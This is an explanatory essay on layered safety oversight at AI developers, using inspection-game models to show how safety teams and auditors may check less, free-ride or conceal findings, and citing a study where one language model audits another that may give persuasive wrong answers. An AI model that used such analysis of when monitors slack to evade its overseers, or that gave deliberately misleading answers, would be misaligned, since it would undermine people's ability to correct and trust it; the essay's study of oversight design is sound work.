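# Multi-tier monitoring in AI developers: safety teams, the bodies that audit them, and the incentives of each

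## The three tiers and the terms used for them

In multi-tier monitoring, one party checks the work of others, and a second party checks the first. Banks and airlines manage risk this way, and several companies that build advanced AI models have promised to do the same.

An AI developer might require its engineers to run a safety test before every training run and before letting an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks on its own) work on the company's systems. The test takes time and may turn up something awkward, so an engineer with a deadline has a reason to skip it. A safety team reviews the runs to verify that the engineers did the test. An audit body, inside or outside the company, verifies that the safety team does these reviews. The board, which wants all of this to happen, can observe very little of it.

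The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six AI companies signed on 29 September 2026, has a similar structure. Business Standard's *US AI accord* lists four layers: technical controls inside the company, an internal team that checks whether the controls work, an external auditor or evaluator who assesses them again, and an independent board committee that receives reports from both. That account and Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) both describe the accord as voluntary, and it sets up no common auditor or single testing method. Layers like these establish who should check whom, but whether each party does so depends on what it gains by checking and what it expects the others to do.

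### Principal, staff and monitor

Economists study delegated work with the principal–agent model. The principal wants the work done and sets the rewards and penalties, and the agent does the work. Here the principal is the board or the owners, and behind them the public. Because "agent" could be confused with AI agents, "staff" is a better name for the bottom tier. These are the engineers, who are accountable for themselves and for the AI agents they run.

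The first problem is hidden action, which economists also call moral hazard. The principal cannot see what the staff do, only a result that partly depends on it. When a training run ends without incident, the staff may have done the safety test, or they may have skipped it and been lucky. A board that rewards staff for such runs therefore rewards luck as well as care.

So the principal hires someone to monitor the staff. Baliga (1999), in *Monitoring and Collusion with "Soft" Information*, gives everyday examples of the resulting three-tier hierarchy: a firm employs an auditor to monitor a manager's costs, or a government employs a regulator to inspect a company. Baliga calls the middle party the "supervisor", which means the same as "monitor". At an AI developer, the monitor is the internal safety team. It is useful because it receives a signal about something the staff know and the principal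 does not.

Signals come in two kinds. Baliga, building on models by the economist Jean Tirole, calls information "hard" if its holder can prove it or hide it but cannot make it up, and "soft" if nobody can verify it. A server log showing that a run started without its test is more or less hard, because the safety team could hide it but would struggle to fabricate it. A researcher's impression that a model behaved evasively is soft.

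Baliga's model is of limited use for safety teams, though, because its supervisor gets the signal without effort, with a fixed probability. The supervisor may misreport or collude with the agent, but it cannot shirk. A real safety team has to spend hours reading logs and repeating tests to get its signal, and nobody above the team sees how much of this work it does. The monitor therefore has a hidden action of its own, which is why an auditor is needed to check whether it does its work.

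### Why the auditor sees reports and not effort

The violation rate, q, is the share of runs in which staff skip the test, and the check rate, p, is the share of runs that the safety team checks. If the team picks runs at random and a check always uncovers a skipped test, the expected share of runs that end in a finding is p × q. In 100 runs, a fairly diligent team overseeing mostly honest staff (p = 0.5, q = 0.1) would therefore report five skipped tests on average, and so would a nearly idle team overseeing staff who skip half their tests (p = 0.1, q = 0.5).

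A report of zero problems is worse, because it could mean that the staff did nothing wrong or that the team never looked. Asking the team how many checks it made helps only a little, because a box ticked after an hour with the logs looks the same as one ticked without opening them.

The auditor can learn about effort only by re-examining some of the cases behind the report. If it finds a violation that the monitor did not report, someone skipped a check, did it badly, or saw the violation and said nothing.

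Monitoring and auditing also differ in timing. The monitor works while the run is being prepared or is under way, and can stop it if it has the power to. The auditor works afterwards, and can only establish what happened and hold someone to account. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2023) notes that external audits are typically snapshots, and that people in other industries often think internal audit steps in too late. This problem is worse at AI developers because they release models so often. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) cites a figure from 2024 of one major model release about every 110 days, so an annual audit would happen once every three releases or so. It lists quarterly, ad-hoc and continuous audits as alternatives, though a continuous audit is close to a second monitor.

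A checker can verify an outcome, such as whether a model stayed within its limits, or a process, such as whether people followed the procedure that should keep it there. In *What boards should demand from AI*, Legara (2026) describes audits of both kinds, which might examine whether a company's practices conform to ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI systems, or whether a specific model performs within approved parameters.

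Audits of outcomes and audits of processes can each miss problems. Outcomes can be good by luck, and processes can be in perfect order on paper while the thing they govern has changed. Erpenbach makes the second point in *Board Oversight of AI*. Her examples include a tool that a company approved for summarising documents and later used to rank them, and a supplier's routine update that changed a system's behaviour without triggering a new assessment. The equivalent in a safety team would be a fully signed-off test that no longer covers what the AI agents do. Gomez and colleagues give some weight to audits of the surrounding systems, such as logging, access controls and incident response, because these audits test whether controls work in live operation. Those systems are probably the most useful place to look for an auditor that wants to know whether a monitor is working.

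### The three lines model

Most large organisations already organise these tiers using the three lines model. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the profession's international association, publishes the standard version. The first line is the operating units, which deliver the product and manage the risks that come with it. The second line is the risk, compliance and safety functions, which the IIA says provide "expertise, support, monitoring, and challenge". The third line is internal audit, which gives the board independent assurance, meaning a statement backed by evidence about whether governance and risk controls work.

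The IIA replaced its paper on the Three Lines Model on 8 July 2026, according to its *Statements of Position*. The new paper keeps the model's core structure, Mims reports in *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model* (2026).

At an AI developer, engineers belong to the first line, the safety team to the second and internal audit to the third, although the units in each line vary by company. Schuett writes that internal auditors "supervise the supervisors". External evaluators are outside the three lines and provide additional assurance. Schuett recommends using them alongside internal audit, not in place of it, because outsiders may lack context and companies may not want to show them sensitive work.

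The lines differ in independence, which affects their incentives. Internal audit answers to the board, which hires and fires the head of audit and approves the audit plan. The second line is part of management. The IIA allows it to report directly to the board, but holds that it is "never fully independent from management" regardless of reporting lines. The executives who set a safety team's budget may well be the ones who want the model shipped.

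The IIA also stresses that the lines are roles rather than departments, so one team can hold two of them. A safety team that builds a safeguard and then certifies it is acting as both staff and monitor, so someone else needs to check that work.

Schuett cites a 2015 survey of 14,518 internal audit professionals in which 75% said their organisation followed the model, but he found no good study of whether it reduces risk. The nearest evidence concerns internal audit alone. In a survey of 37 heads of internal audit at multinationals in Germany, managers of audited units perceived a greater decline in risk than managers of units that had no audit. This is weak support for such a common structure, because the survey was small and measured only perceived risk. Randomised trials of company organisation are hardly feasible, so much of the case for or against a third tier has to come from reasoning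 about incentives and from experiments on smaller versions of the problem.

### Equilibrium, and a running example

That reasoning uses game theory, whose central idea is the Nash equilibrium. This is a set of choices, one for each party, where no party could do better by changing only its own. Behaviour can settle there even if no party likes the result.

Some situations have no such resting point if everyone acts predictably. In a football penalty kick, for example, if the kicker always shoots left, the goalkeeper will always dive left, and the kicker should then shoot right. The only stable arrangement is a mixed equilibrium, in which each party acts at random, with probabilities that leave the others unable to do better by changing theirs.

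Each side's proportions depend on the *other* side's gains and losses, because they must leave the other side indifferent between its options. The idea applies even if nobody in a company deliberately chooses at random. When a safety team spot-checks some runs and some engineers cut corners on some days, their behavior looks the same from outside as random choice.

The example has one engineer and one safety team, with no auditor yet. The engineer either runs the safety test or skips it. The team, which does not know what the engineer did, either checks the run or leaves it alone. Four numbers describe what is at stake, in any unit one likes:

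- g = 2 is the engineer's gain from a violation, here the time that skipping the test saves.
- F = 10 is the engineer's penalty if the team catches the violation.
- c = 1 is the team's cost of making a check.
- r = 2 is the team's reward for a catch.

The arithmetic rests on three simplifying assumptions. First, a check always uncovers a skipped test. Second, an engineer who gets caught keeps the time saved, so the engineer's payoff is 2 − 10 = −8. Third, the team loses nothing when it misses a violation, because the harm falls on the principal.

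| | Team checks | Team does not check |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer runs the test | engineer 0, team −1 | engineer 0, team 0 |
| Engineer skips the test | engineer −8, team +1 | engineer +2, team 0 |

The unknowns are the violation rate q and the check rate p. The last simplification is the least realistic, since real safety teams usually care about the harm they exist to prevent. It isolates the case where only pay and career motivate a monitor to work. An auditor who penalises the team for missed violations would change the outcome.

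### Four ways for a check to fail

Suppose the engineer skips the test, the run goes ahead and the safety team raises no alarm. The board sees one failure, which has at least four possible explanations.

The team may not have looked, which is called lazy monitoring. A check costs c whether or not there is anything to find, and the report doesn't show whether the team did one.

The team may also have left the matter to others, such as a second reviewer or the auditor who will go over the run later. Such reliance is not wrong in itself. Under internal audit's own Standard 9.5, quoted in the IIA's *The Case for Integrated Assurance* (2026), heads of internal audit should coordinate with other assurance providers and consider relying on their work, partly to avoid duplication. Reliance becomes free-riding when a party checks less because it expects another's check to be enough, and the other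 party may be doing the same. Two teams can also innocently leave a gap, each wrongly assuming that the other is covering a risk. Schuett counts this among the gaps that clearly assigned roles should close, but he also reports the opposite worry about the three lines, quoting Davies and Zhivitskaya: "when there are several people in charge—no one really is".

A team may also find the skipped test and not report it. This is called collusion if the team has an understanding with the engineer. A team can also withhold a finding without any such understanding, for instance because the managers who fund it would not welcome the news.

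The remaining possibility is that the team lacked the skill to recognise the violation or the authority to act on it. Schuett reports, from work on banks, that second-line functions often lack the expertise to challenge the first line. The second line can also depend too much on the first, sometimes seeing only what the first line chooses to show it, and it may not realise this. Under the White House accord, companies should empower their internal teams, and those teams should make sure that problems get fixed. A purely advisory team lacks the authority to do that.

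Only shirking, free-riding and concealment are failures of the monitor's incentives. A larger r or a penalty for misses might fix them. Neither would help a team that lacks the skill to read an unfamiliar log or the power to halt a run, and a penalty would punish people for something they could not control. Whoever staffed the team and set its powers is responsible for those failures. An auditor who finds an unreported violation therefore has to ask what the team did with the case. If nobody opened the logs, the team shirked or left the job to someone else. If an analyst wrote a worried note that was never acted on, the auditor needs to find out who stopped it.

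## Lazy monitoring: why a safety team may stop checking

Lazy monitoring means choosing to check less than duty requires, because checking is costly and nobody above the monitor can see its effort. The people who do it may be busy with other work. The cost c may be an afternoon that an analyst would rather spend on research, or on a release an executive is waiting for.

Suppose the developer's policy requires the team to check every run. The inspection game, a standard model of tax audits, ticket inspections and arms control, predicts how many runs the team will check if it considers only its own payoffs.

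### Solving the game

The team cannot see whether a particular run hides a skipped test, but it has some idea of how often engineers skip. A check costs c for certain and brings in r with probability q, so its expected value to the team is

q × r − c = 2q − 1.

Not checking the run is worth 0 to the team, so it prefers to check only when engineers skip more than half the tests. It is indifferent when they skip exactly half (q = c/r = 50%).

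An engineer who skips the test gains g and pays F with probability p, which comes to

g − p × F = 2 − 10p.

Running the test gives the engineer a payoff of 0, so the engineer does better by skipping it if the team checks fewer than 20% of runs. At p = g/F = 20%, the engineer is indifferent between running the test and skipping it.

No outcome is stable if the team and the engineers each always make the same choice. If the team checked every run, engineers would stop skipping tests. The team would then lose 1 per run on checks that found nothing, so it would stop checking, and engineers would start skipping again. In the only equilibrium, which is mixed, engineers skip the test in 50% of runs and the team checks 20%, even though its policy is to check every run. In 100 runs, engineers skip 50 tests, the team catches 10 of them, and 40 untested runs go ahead without anyone noticing.

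This holds only if F is larger than g and r is larger than c. If a catch is worth less to the team than the effort of checking, the team never checks and every engineer skips. Rauhut and Junker derive the same two formulas for criminals and police in *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making* (2009). They credit the model to George Tsebelis, who published it in 1989 and 1990.

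### Why a heavier penalty leads to less checking

The team's payoffs determine the violation rate, c/r, and the engineers' payoffs determine the check rate, g/F. A board that changes one party's incentives therefore changes the other party's behaviour.

| Change | Check rate p | Violation rate q | Caught per 100 runs | Missed per 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 50% | 10 | 40 |
| Penalty F doubles to 20 | 10% | 50% | 5 | 45 |
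| Reward r doubles to 4 | 20% | 25% | 5 | 20 |
| Checking cost c halves to 0.5 | 20% | 25% | 5 | 20 |
| Engineer's gain g halves to 1 | 10% | 50% | 5 | 45 |

When the board doubles the penalty, engineers at first stop skipping the safety test, because the team still checks 20% of runs and the expected payoff from skipping is 2 − 0.2 × 20 = −2. The team then finds no violations, so it cuts back its checks. Once it checks only 10% of runs, engineers are willing to skip again. Violations return to 50%, and the team now checks half as many runs as before. Making the safety test quicker, which lowers g, fails in the same way.

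Doubling the team's reward works much better. A catch is now worth 4, so the team would check every run if engineers still skipped half their tests. The engineers have to cut violations to 25% before the team is willing to leave most runs unchecked. The check rate returns to its original level because the engineers' trade-off has not changed.

The team reports five catches instead of ten in every altered row of the table. A board that judges its reforms by these reports could not tell whether a reform had halved violations or halved checking.

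The argument assumes that both sides adjust fully. A penalty deters for as long as the team keeps checking at its old rate, which it could do for some time out of habit.

### A team that cares about the outcome

So far a missed violation has cost the team nothing. To drop that assumption, let v be the loss the team feels when an untested run goes ahead that a check would have stopped. A check on a bad run is then worth r + v instead of r, and the team is indifferent at

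q = c / (r + v).

With v = 8, violations fall from 50% to 1/(2 + 8) = 10%, and the team misses 8 violations in 100 runs instead of 40. Its check rate is still 20% because that depends on the engineers. In this equilibrium, a conscientious team checks as often as an indifferent one, but the engineers it monitors commit fewer violations.

Violations never reach zero, however large v is. If no engineer ever committed a violation, even a devoted team would incur c by checking and find nothing, so it would have better uses for its time. Reducing violations to 1% requires v = 98.

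The loss v also counts as a reason to check only if the check comes early enough to prevent the harm. If a team reads logs a week after the run, it is too late to prevent the harm, so v gives the team no reason to read them, even if it would deeply regret what it found.

Some people care about doing the job properly whether or not they catch anyone. This motivation lowers c instead of raising r. If it reduces c to zero, the team checks every run and no engineer skips. Pride in checking can therefore produce a result that concern about harm cannot, as long as it lasts through months of clean logs.

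### Committing to a check rate

So far, the engineer and the team have each chosen without seeing the other's choice. In *Inspection games*, Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002) also consider an inspector who announces a strategy and commits to it, which they call leadership.

Suppose the team commits to checking 21% of runs, picked at random, and the engineers believe it. Skipping the test is now worth 2 − 0.21 × 10 = −0.1, so every engineer runs it. One extra percentage point of checking cuts violations from 50% to zero. Von Stengel (2016), in *Recursive inspection games*, finds a similar result for an inspector with a limited number of inspections to spread over time. An inspector who commits uses the same random schedule as one who doesn't, but the other side obeys the rules as long as inspections remain.

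The team's promise to keep checking is hard to keep because, once engineers comply, each check lowers the team's payoff by 1 and finds nothing. The team would gain by quietly stopping, so something outside it has to enforce the promise. A computer could draw the runs to be checked and block each one until an analyst signs it off, but the analyst could still sign without reviewing the run carefully. Effort is much harder to enforce than a number of reviews. One way to test for it is to plant violations and see whether analysts catch them.

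It also matters who commits to the check rate. A team that cares only about r would lose 0.21 per run at 21%, so it would rather commit to 19%, where every engineer skips and it gains 0.19 per run from the catches. A team with v = 8 would much prefer 21%, because it would lose about 6.3 per run at 19% from the violations it missed, and 0.8 per run without any commitment. Someone who bears the harm should therefore set the check rate, which means the board if the team doesn't bear it.

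### What people do in the laboratory

The penalty result sounds wrong to most people, but it has been tested experimentally. In *Higher Punishment, Less Control?*, Rauhut (2009) had 196 people at the University of Leipzig play an extended version of the inspection game. According to Rauhut and Junker's description of the design, participants first earned money in a quiz and then played 30 rounds in changing groups of four. Two members of each group could steal from each other, and each had an inspector. A theft gained the thief 5 points and cost the victim 10. An inspection cost the inspector 5 points, and catching a thief earned 10. The penalty for being caught was 6 points in 15 rounds and 25 in the other 15, with the order reversed in half of the sessions.

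In equilibrium, the heavier penalty should leave thefts at 5/10 = 50% and reduce inspections from 5/6 = 83% to 5/25 = 20%. In the experiment, both fell. *Crime and Punishment* (Rauhut 2006), a preliminary analysis of the same experiment, reports drops of about 21 percentage points in thefts and 15 in inspections, compared with equilibrium drops of 0 and 63.

Much of this gap comes from the inspectors, who checked too rarely when the penalty was low and too often when it was high. Stealing less is a sensible response to inspectors who check too often under a heavy penalty. Rauhut and Junker also ran simulations with players who misjudged others' behaviour or chose partly at random, and concluded that real people do both. They argue that punishment deters because people do not fully work through the strategic reasoning.

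This is good news for boards that rely on penalties, but it is unclear how far it applies to a safety team. Inspectors may have been slow to adjust partly because they had so little to lose. At Rauhut's exchange rate, an inspection cost ten cents, and a point was worth five times as much to a thief. Inspectors also learned after each round what the person they were watching had done, while a safety team never hears about most of the violations it misses. That could make a real team even slower to notice that engineers have started to comply. On the other hand, a team has years to adjust, and the experiment lasted 30 rounds. Rauhut found that people learned slowly in this game, so their behaviour may still have been changing when it ended.

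Rauhut (2015), in *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?*, similarly tested the effect of rewards for inspectors in an experiment with 200 people. Higher rewards reduced theft, as in the equilibrium, but also increased inspections, which the equilibrium rules out. Across the two experiments, people responded both to their own incentives and to the other side's. Raising either r or F reduced violations, but raising r led to more checks and raising F led to fewer.

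*Encouraging compliance* (Nosenzo, Offerman and colleagues, 2014) compared fines for people who break a standard with bonuses for people who keep it. The standard analysis it tested predicts that fines reduce violations and bonuses increase them, and fines were effective in the experiment. The apparent conflict with the penalty paradox depends on who receives the fine and who pays the bonus. If the inspecting party keeps the fine, raising F also raises r, which reduces violations. If it has to pay a bonus to every compliant person it inspects, checking becomes more expensive. In the running example, a bonus of 1 from the team's own budget makes a check worth 2q − 1 − (1 − q), which is zero only when violations reach 67%.

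### Two language models in the same game

*AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) puts two language models in these roles. A "solver" answers a question and may give a persuasive wrong answer. An "auditor" decides whether to have the answer examined. Despite its name, the auditor does the monitor's job, since nothing else checks the solver.

Their equilibrium has the same form. The auditor's check rate is the solver's extra gain from a bad answer divided by the gap between its reward for a clean verdict and its reward for a bad one, which is g/F. Their violation rate includes a further cost, which the auditor pays when it challenges a good answer. If f is that cost,

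q = (c + f) / (r + f),

and with f = 0 this is c/r again. A safety team pays something like f when it holds up a clean run and the people waiting for it complain. In the running example f = 1 raises violations from 50% to 67%, exactly as the bonus did. Managers who make a team pay for false alarms therefore get more violations, unless they reward its catches more as well.

Agarwal and colleagues also point out that the mixed equilibrium is generally not a stable attractor, so two models that learn gradually may never settle there. They propose changing the rewards during training to keep the pair near a state where the solver behaves well and the auditor seldom has to act. Fixed rewards cannot keep the models there because that state is not an equilibrium.

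The researchers tested this on programming problems, using a small open model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, as both solver and auditor. The solver wrote a program or declined to answer. The auditor then either accepted the program or wrote a test that it predicted the program would fail. After each of 80 rounds of training, a controller chose among eight sets of rewards, favouring those that had recently led to good results on separate problems. The researchers define the hallucination rate as the share of all attempts in which the solver submitted a wrong program.

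Under the changing rewards, this rate fell from 61.9% to 28.6%. It ended at 59.8% and 60.8% under two fixed sets of rewards, and at 62.2% when the solver trained alone. The final rate under the changing rewards was therefore 52% lower than the best of the alternatives. On 400 problems from another benchmark, LiveCodeBench, the rate was 56.8% under the changing rewards and 84.0% under one of the fixed sets.

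Part of the improvement came from declining to answer. On LiveCodeBench, the solver abstained much more often than the model trained with that fixed scheme. A larger share of the programs it submitted were correct, but it solved fewer problems overall. Each method had only one training run, so some of the difference could be chance.

The researchers had tests for every program, so their controller knew which wrong answers the auditor had missed and could adjust the rewards accordingly. A board can't adjust a safety team's rewards this way because it has no list of what the team missed. The experiment also didn't raise the penalty alone and measure whether the auditor checked less, so it is evidence that adjusting rewards can work better than keeping them fixed, but it provides little evidence about the penalty paradox.

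### When the team reports no findings

A board knows how many violations its safety team reports, but a diligent team and a nearly idle one can report the same number. *Black Sheep or Scapegoats?* (Buechel and Muehlheusser, 2016) works out how much checking a board can get when it pays the team based on that number alone.

In the model, staff differ in how much they gain from a violation and know how likely detection is. The board sees only the number of detections. In the simplest example, gains are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the penalty is 1, and the team checks a share p of runs. The violation rate is then q = 1 − p, and the share of runs that end in a detection is p × (1 − p). A team therefore detects violations in 16% of runs whether it checks 80% of runs and violations occur in 20%, or it checks 20% and violations occur in 80%.

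Because the board must pay both teams the same, a team that cares only about pay will choose the cheaper check rate of 20%. No payment based on detections can change this, even if the board has unlimited money. The board can induce a check rate of at most 50%, where detections peak, so it cannot get violations below 50% either. Doubling the penalty moves the peak to a check rate of 25% but leaves the lowest achievable violation rate at 50%. With some other distributions of gains, a heavier penalty makes violations more common. The penalty paradox therefore also holds in a model where staff know the check rate in advance.

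In the extreme case of this example, the team can report zero findings either by checking every run, which deters everyone, or by checking none. A board that rewards clean reports should expect the team to check no runs.

Paying a monitor for each catch can make it check less if it already cares strongly about preventing violations. Buechel and Muehlheusser add a monitor that dislikes every violation, caught or not, and whose costs rise with the square of its check rate. Suppose full checking costs 1. A monitor that values each avoided violation at 1.5 checks 75% of runs without a bonus, but only 58% if the board pays it 2 per catch. Its checks deter violations, and the bonus gives it a reason to want some violations to catch. For a monitor that values each avoided violation at only 0.5, the same bonus raises checking from 25% to 42%. In the running example, a higher r always reduced violations,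 but the engineers in that example could not see the check rate and respond to it. Engineers who work alongside a safety team probably have a fair idea of how often it opens their logs, so a board should find out how much its team cares about preventing violations before paying for catches.

A real board can also have an auditor re-examine runs that the team did not flag. The two teams each report 16 violations in 100 runs, but the remaining 84 runs contain 4 violations if the team checked 80% of runs and 64 if it checked 20%. Re-examining ten of those 84 runs would almost certainly show which team it was. However, a safety team that expects this audit may leave more of the checking to the auditor.

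## Free-riding on the auditor: the equilibrium with three tiers

When an auditor re-examines runs that the safety team has already dealt with, the team has more reason to check them carefully, because it may face consequences if the auditor finds a violation it left alone. But engineers who fear the auditor skip fewer tests, so each of the team's checks is less likely to find anything. The three-player inspection game shows how these two effects balance.

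### Solving the game with an auditor

The engineer and the team keep the payoffs they had before (g = 2, F = 10, c = 1, r = 2). The auditor re-examines a share a of all runs, which it picks at random without knowing which ones the team checked. If it finds a skipped test in a run that the team left unchecked, the engineer pays F and the team pays a penalty, L. Three more numbers describe the auditor's side of the game:

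- L = 20 is the team's penalty for a violation that the auditor finds.
- k = 2 is the auditor's cost of re-examining a run.
- b = 9 is the auditor's reward for a find.

Checks and audits always uncover a skipped test, and the auditor earns nothing for a violation that the team has already caught.

An engineer who skips the test escapes only if neither the team nor the auditor looks at the run, which happens with probability (1 − p)(1 − a). The chance of getting caught is therefore p + a − pa. As in the two-party game, the engineer is indifferent when this chance equals g/F, or 20%. Solving for the check rate gives

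p = (g/F − a) / (1 − a).

The team expects q × r − c from a check. Leaving the run alone used to be worth nothing, but now it costs the team L whenever there was a violation and the auditor finds it, so it is worth −q × a × L. The team is indifferent when

q = c / (r + aL).

The auditor finds an unchecked violation in a share q(1 − p) of the runs it opens, so its own indifference condition is

q(1 − p)b = k.

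Substituting the first two formulas into the third gives (2 + 20a)(1 − a) = 3.6, which has the solutions a = 10% and a = 80%. The second would require a negative check rate, so a = 10%, which gives q = 1/4 = 25% and p = 0.1/0.9 = 11.1%.

The auditor halves violations, from 50% to 25%, and the safety team nearly halves its checking, from 20% of runs to 11.1%. If the team kept checking 20% of runs after the auditor arrived, an engineer who skipped a test would face a 28% chance of getting caught. No engineer would then skip, so the team would cut its checks until the chance was back at 20%. The team is free-riding, even if it cuts back only because its checks find less than they used to, without thinking about the auditor.

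### Changing the rewards and penalties

In the table below, each row after the second changes one number from the second row. "Untested runs that go ahead" are runs where a test was skipped and the team did not catch it. The auditor finds some of these after the run is over.

| Case | Audit rate a | Check rate p | Violation rate q | Untested runs that go ahead, per 100 | Violations nobody finds, per 100 |
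|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No auditor | 0% | 20% | 50% | 40 | 40 |
| Auditor with b = 9, L = 20 | 10% | 11.1% | 25% | 22.2 | 20 |
| Auditor's reward b rises to 12 | 20% | 0% | 16.7% | 16.7 | 13.3 |
| Team's penalty L doubles to 40 | 4.4% | 16.3% | 26.6% | 22.2 | 21.2 |
| Engineer's penalty F doubles to 20 | 10% | 0% | 22.2% | 22.2 | 20 |
| Team's reward r doubles to 4 | 0% | 20% | 25% | 20 | 20 |

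With b = 12, the auditor re-examines a fifth of all runs, which is enough to keep engineers in check, so the team never opens a log. If b rises further, the team stays idle and the violation rate, k/b, keeps falling, reaching 10% at b = 20. If the auditor earns 5 or less per find, it does not audit, and the result is the two-party game again. All three parties are active only when b lies between 5 and 12.

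In the row with L = 40, doubling the team's penalty for missed violations leads engineers to skip a few more tests. A board might make this change after discovering that its safety team has been slacking, and the team does then check more, 16.3% of runs instead of 11.1%. But this leaves fewer unchecked violations for the auditor to find, so the auditor cuts its audits by more than half. The team's expected penalty for leaving a violation alone, a × L, therefore falls slightly, from 2 to about 1.8.

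The number of untested runs that go ahead does not change, because it depends on the auditor's costs and rewards. As long as the auditor audits some runs but not all, q(1 − p) must equal k/b, which is 2/9, or 22.2%. The board can shift violations between the team and the engineers by punishing either group, but it can reduce the harm from untested runs only by making audits cheaper or increasing the auditor's reward for finding a violation, unless it changes something else so much that the auditor stops auditing.

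The last row is an example of this. When the team earns 4 per catch, unchecked violations are so rare that an audit is worth 1.8 to the auditor but costs 2, so the auditor stops auditing. The violation rate is the same as it was with the auditor and the lower reward, but two fewer untested runs go ahead because the team catches its violations in time. At least in this example, a board that can pay its safety team properly may therefore gain as much from doing so as from hiring an auditor.

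These results depend heavily on the assumption that audits are perfect. If an audit caught a skipped test only half the time, the auditor would expect to gain 0.4 × 0.5 × 9 = 1.8 from its first audit in the original two-party equilibrium, less than the audit's cost of 2. So it would never audit, and violations would stay at 50%.

### When the auditor's rate is fixed

In the table, the auditor reduces its effort whenever it expects to find less. An auditor following a plan set by the board would not do this.

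Günter Fandel and Jan Trockel, two economists at the University of Hagen, studied a version with a fixed rate in *Stockkeeping and controlling under game theoretic aspects* (2008). A materials manager decides how much stock a factory should order, and can either calculate the right quantity or save time by going by instinct. A controller checks the decision, either closely or superficially. If the manager went by instinct and the controller checked superficially, top management discovers both failures with a certain probability and punishes both people.

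A follow-up paper, *Der Einfluss von Kostenabweichungen auf das Nash-Gleichgewicht in einem nicht-kooperativen Disponenten-Controller-Spiel* (Fandel and Trockel, 2008), solves this game in mixed strategies and reaches the same formulas for q and p as above, in different symbols. Here g is the time the manager saves, and F is the penalty plus the bonus the manager loses when the controller catches a bad order. The paper makes the penalty grow with the extra cost that the bad order causes. Larger penalties and a higher chance of discovery by top management both lead to better planning and less intensive checks. When that chance is high enough, the manager nearly always plans properly and the controller hardly ever checks closely.

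A harsher penalty works in their game, but in the table a harsher penalty on the team slightly increases violations. In the running example, if the auditor re-examines 10% of runs whatever it finds, doubling L to 40 reduces violations from 25% to 1/(2 + 4) = 16.7%, and the team's check rate stays at 11.1%. If the auditor can adjust its rate, the same change raises violations to 26.6%. A board that wants to threaten its safety team with penalties should therefore fix the number of audits first.

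A fixed audit rate of 21% would also deter every engineer, as a committed check rate of 21% did. The board can commit to that rate by writing the number of audits into the plan it approves, which gives the top tier the leadership that Avenhaus and colleagues describe. The auditor's pay couldn't depend on finds, though, because there would be none.

In a later paper, Fandel and Trockel dropped the fixed probability and made top management a player with its own choice. *Avoiding non-optimal management decisions by applying a three-person inspection game* (Fandel and Trockel, 2013) looks for the conditions under which poor management, poor monitoring and poor review coincide in equilibrium. It also finds that the effects of penalties and bonuses on the manager and the controller can cancel each other out.

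Both results have counterparts in the running example. If a catch is worth less to the team than a check costs (r < c), and a find is worth less to the auditor than an audit costs (b < k), then engineers skip every test, the team checks nothing and the auditor audits nothing. No penalty on the team, however large, changes this, because the team incurs it only if somebody audits. With the payoffs in the second row of the table, the three failures still occur together in 20 runs out of 100. In the last row, the team's reward for a catch rises by 2 and its expected penalty for a miss falls by 2, so the changes cancel and the violation rate stays the same.

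### When an auditor makes the team work harder

In every case so far, more auditing has meant less checking by the safety team. This depends on the team having some reason to check without the auditor. If its members get no credit for the problems they catch, or are resented for catching them, the team will not check at all until somebody holds it accountable.

The next table compares a team with r = 2 and a team with r = 0 at several fixed audit rates. L is 20 throughout.

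| Audit rate | Check rate, r = 2 | Check rate, r = 0 | Violation rate, r = 2 | Violation rate, r = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 0% | 50% | 100% |
| 4% | 16.7% | 0% | 35.7% | 100% |
| 6% | 14.9% | 14.9% | 31.3% | 83.3% |
| 10% | 11.1% | 11.1% | 25% | 50% |
| 15% | 5.9% | 5.9% | 20% | 33.3% |
| 21% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

When the auditor re-examines 4% of runs, the unrewarded team doesn't check. Even if every engineer skips the test, the team's expected penalty is 0.8, which is less than the cost of a check. Once the audit rate passes 5%, the expected penalty exceeds that cost and the team starts to check. After that it behaves like the rewarded team and checks less as the auditor re-examines more runs, until a strong enough auditor lets it stop again.

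In *Effects of Increasing Enforcement on Firm Value and Financial Reporting Quality*, Ewert and Wagenhofer (2016) derive a smoother version of this pattern for company accounts. Their model has a manager who can inflate reported earnings, an accounting firm that audits the report, and a public agency that investigates some reports after publication. The accounting firm corresponds to the monitor in the hierarchy, and the agency corresponds to the auditor, although accounting researchers, including Ewert and Wagenhofer, call the accounting firm the auditor.

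The manager first sees the figure recorded in the company's accounting system. If it is low, the manager can try to report a high one to earn a bonus. The accounting firm then decides how much effort to put into the audit. More effort makes the firm more likely to learn both the recorded figure and the true result, in which case it corrects the report. After publication, the agency discovers the recorded figure with a given probability, which represents the strength of enforcement. If the published report differs from that figure and the accounting firm can't show that the report is right, the manager loses the bonus, and the accounting firm and the company both bear costs.

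The accounting firm earns a fixed fee, so its only reason to make an effort is to avoid those costs. Its best level of effort is proportional to the probability that the manager has inflated the report it is auditing, multiplied by the probability that the agency would discover the inflation. Stronger enforcement raises the second probability but lowers the first, since managers inflate less when they expect discovery.

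As a rough calculation, suppose the share of inflated reports falls in a straight line as the agency's chance of discovery rises, reaching zero when discovery is certain. The product of the share and the chance is then proportional to 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 when the chance is 10%, 0.25 when it is 50%, and 0.09 again when it is 90%. In the full model, which also lets the manager respond to the accounting firm, audit effort starts at zero, peaks when the chance of discovery is somewhere above 50%, and returns to zero when enforcement is perfect. Economists call enforcement and auditing complements where they rise together and substitutes where one replaces the other.

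The published version of the paper, *Effects of Increasing Enforcement on Financial Reporting Quality and Audit Quality* (Ewert and Wagenhofer, 2019), is a little more cautious. In it, auditing and enforcement "can be" substitutes in a strong regime, and stronger enforcement may improve or impair the quality of reports and audits, depending on the risks of the business, the accounting system and the scope of auditing relative to enforcement. *Corporate Fraud, Governance and Auditing* (Pagano and Immordino, 2008) finds a similar hump-shaped pattern in a different model, where shareholders choose how good an audit to buy, knowing that managers may bribe the auditor. For a given scheme of managers' pay, shareholders do best to rely on auditing when external governance is neither very weak nor very strong.

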